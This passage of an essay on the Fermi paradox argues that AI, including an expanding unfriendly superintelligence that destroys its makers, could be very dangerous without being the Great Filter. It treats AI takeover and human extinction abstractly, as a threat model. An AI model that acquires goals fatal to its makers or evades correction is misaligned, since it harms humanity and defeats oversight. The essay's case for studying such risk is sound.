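But a machine does not need conscious experiences to spread. The cube-maker might have none and would still build probes if they led to more cubes. Hanson gives the example of crabgrass, which takes over a lawn without having any purpose. A self-replicating probe would need a working factory and instructions to copy itself, whether or not it was conscious. A machine also does not stop working because the people who wanted its products are gone. A solar-powered mine would keep digging until it broke down or was told to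 stop, and one that could repair itself might continue for a very long time.

In a more plausible version, careful designers would build machines that act only on request and shut down when requests stop. Those machines would stay home after their makers died out. But every species would have to build all of its powerful machines this way, since even one machine with a standing instruction to explore would be an exception. A guardian would also have a strong reason to act long before its people disappeared, perhaps by making it easier for them to raise children.

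The timing is also a problem. Dougan's forecast still leaves about 2 billion people in 2200 and a billion in 2300. They would have centuries to build self-replicating probes and would need only one successful launch. The forecast is doubtful over such a long period because it applies one average to everybody. A community of a million people that grew by 1% a year would have about 145 million members after 500 years, more than ten times the number Dougan expects in the whole world by then. If children tended to keep their parents' preference for large families, the decline would eventually reverse. Dougan says extinction is the only plausible outcome, but he offers no reason why such communities should vanish in every species.

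His inference about consciousness fails because an empty sky is evidence about what alien machines are like only if alien machines have existed. If life is so rare that none were ever built, the sky would be empty whether or not machines can be conscious.

### A danger that is not a filter

AI could be very likely to destroy us without explaining the silence, though people sometimes take the reply from expansion as reassurance. Suppose the chance that a star produces an expanding civilization is 10^−22, which is equivalent to 22 successive tenfold reductions. If AI destroyed nine out of ten civilizations at our stage, it would account for only one of those reductions. A 90% chance of extinction would be the most important fact about our future, but astronomers would see almost the same empty sky if AI were perfectly safe.

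An AI that expands into space would be just as fatal to its makers as one that doesn't. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* points out that people who consider an expanding AI the main threat to humanity should expect most of the filter to be behind us, because if many species had reached our stage, some of their machines would probably have arrived by now. The belief that AI is very dangerous therefore fits well with the belief that we are alone. In the post's example, a planet has a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a one in ten chance of surviving superintelligence.

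If the Great Filter is early, we may be the first species within view to try building a superintelligence, so astronomical observations can't show what happens to species that build one. To estimate the danger, researchers have to study the machines themselves, including what goals they acquire in training and whether people can still correct them.
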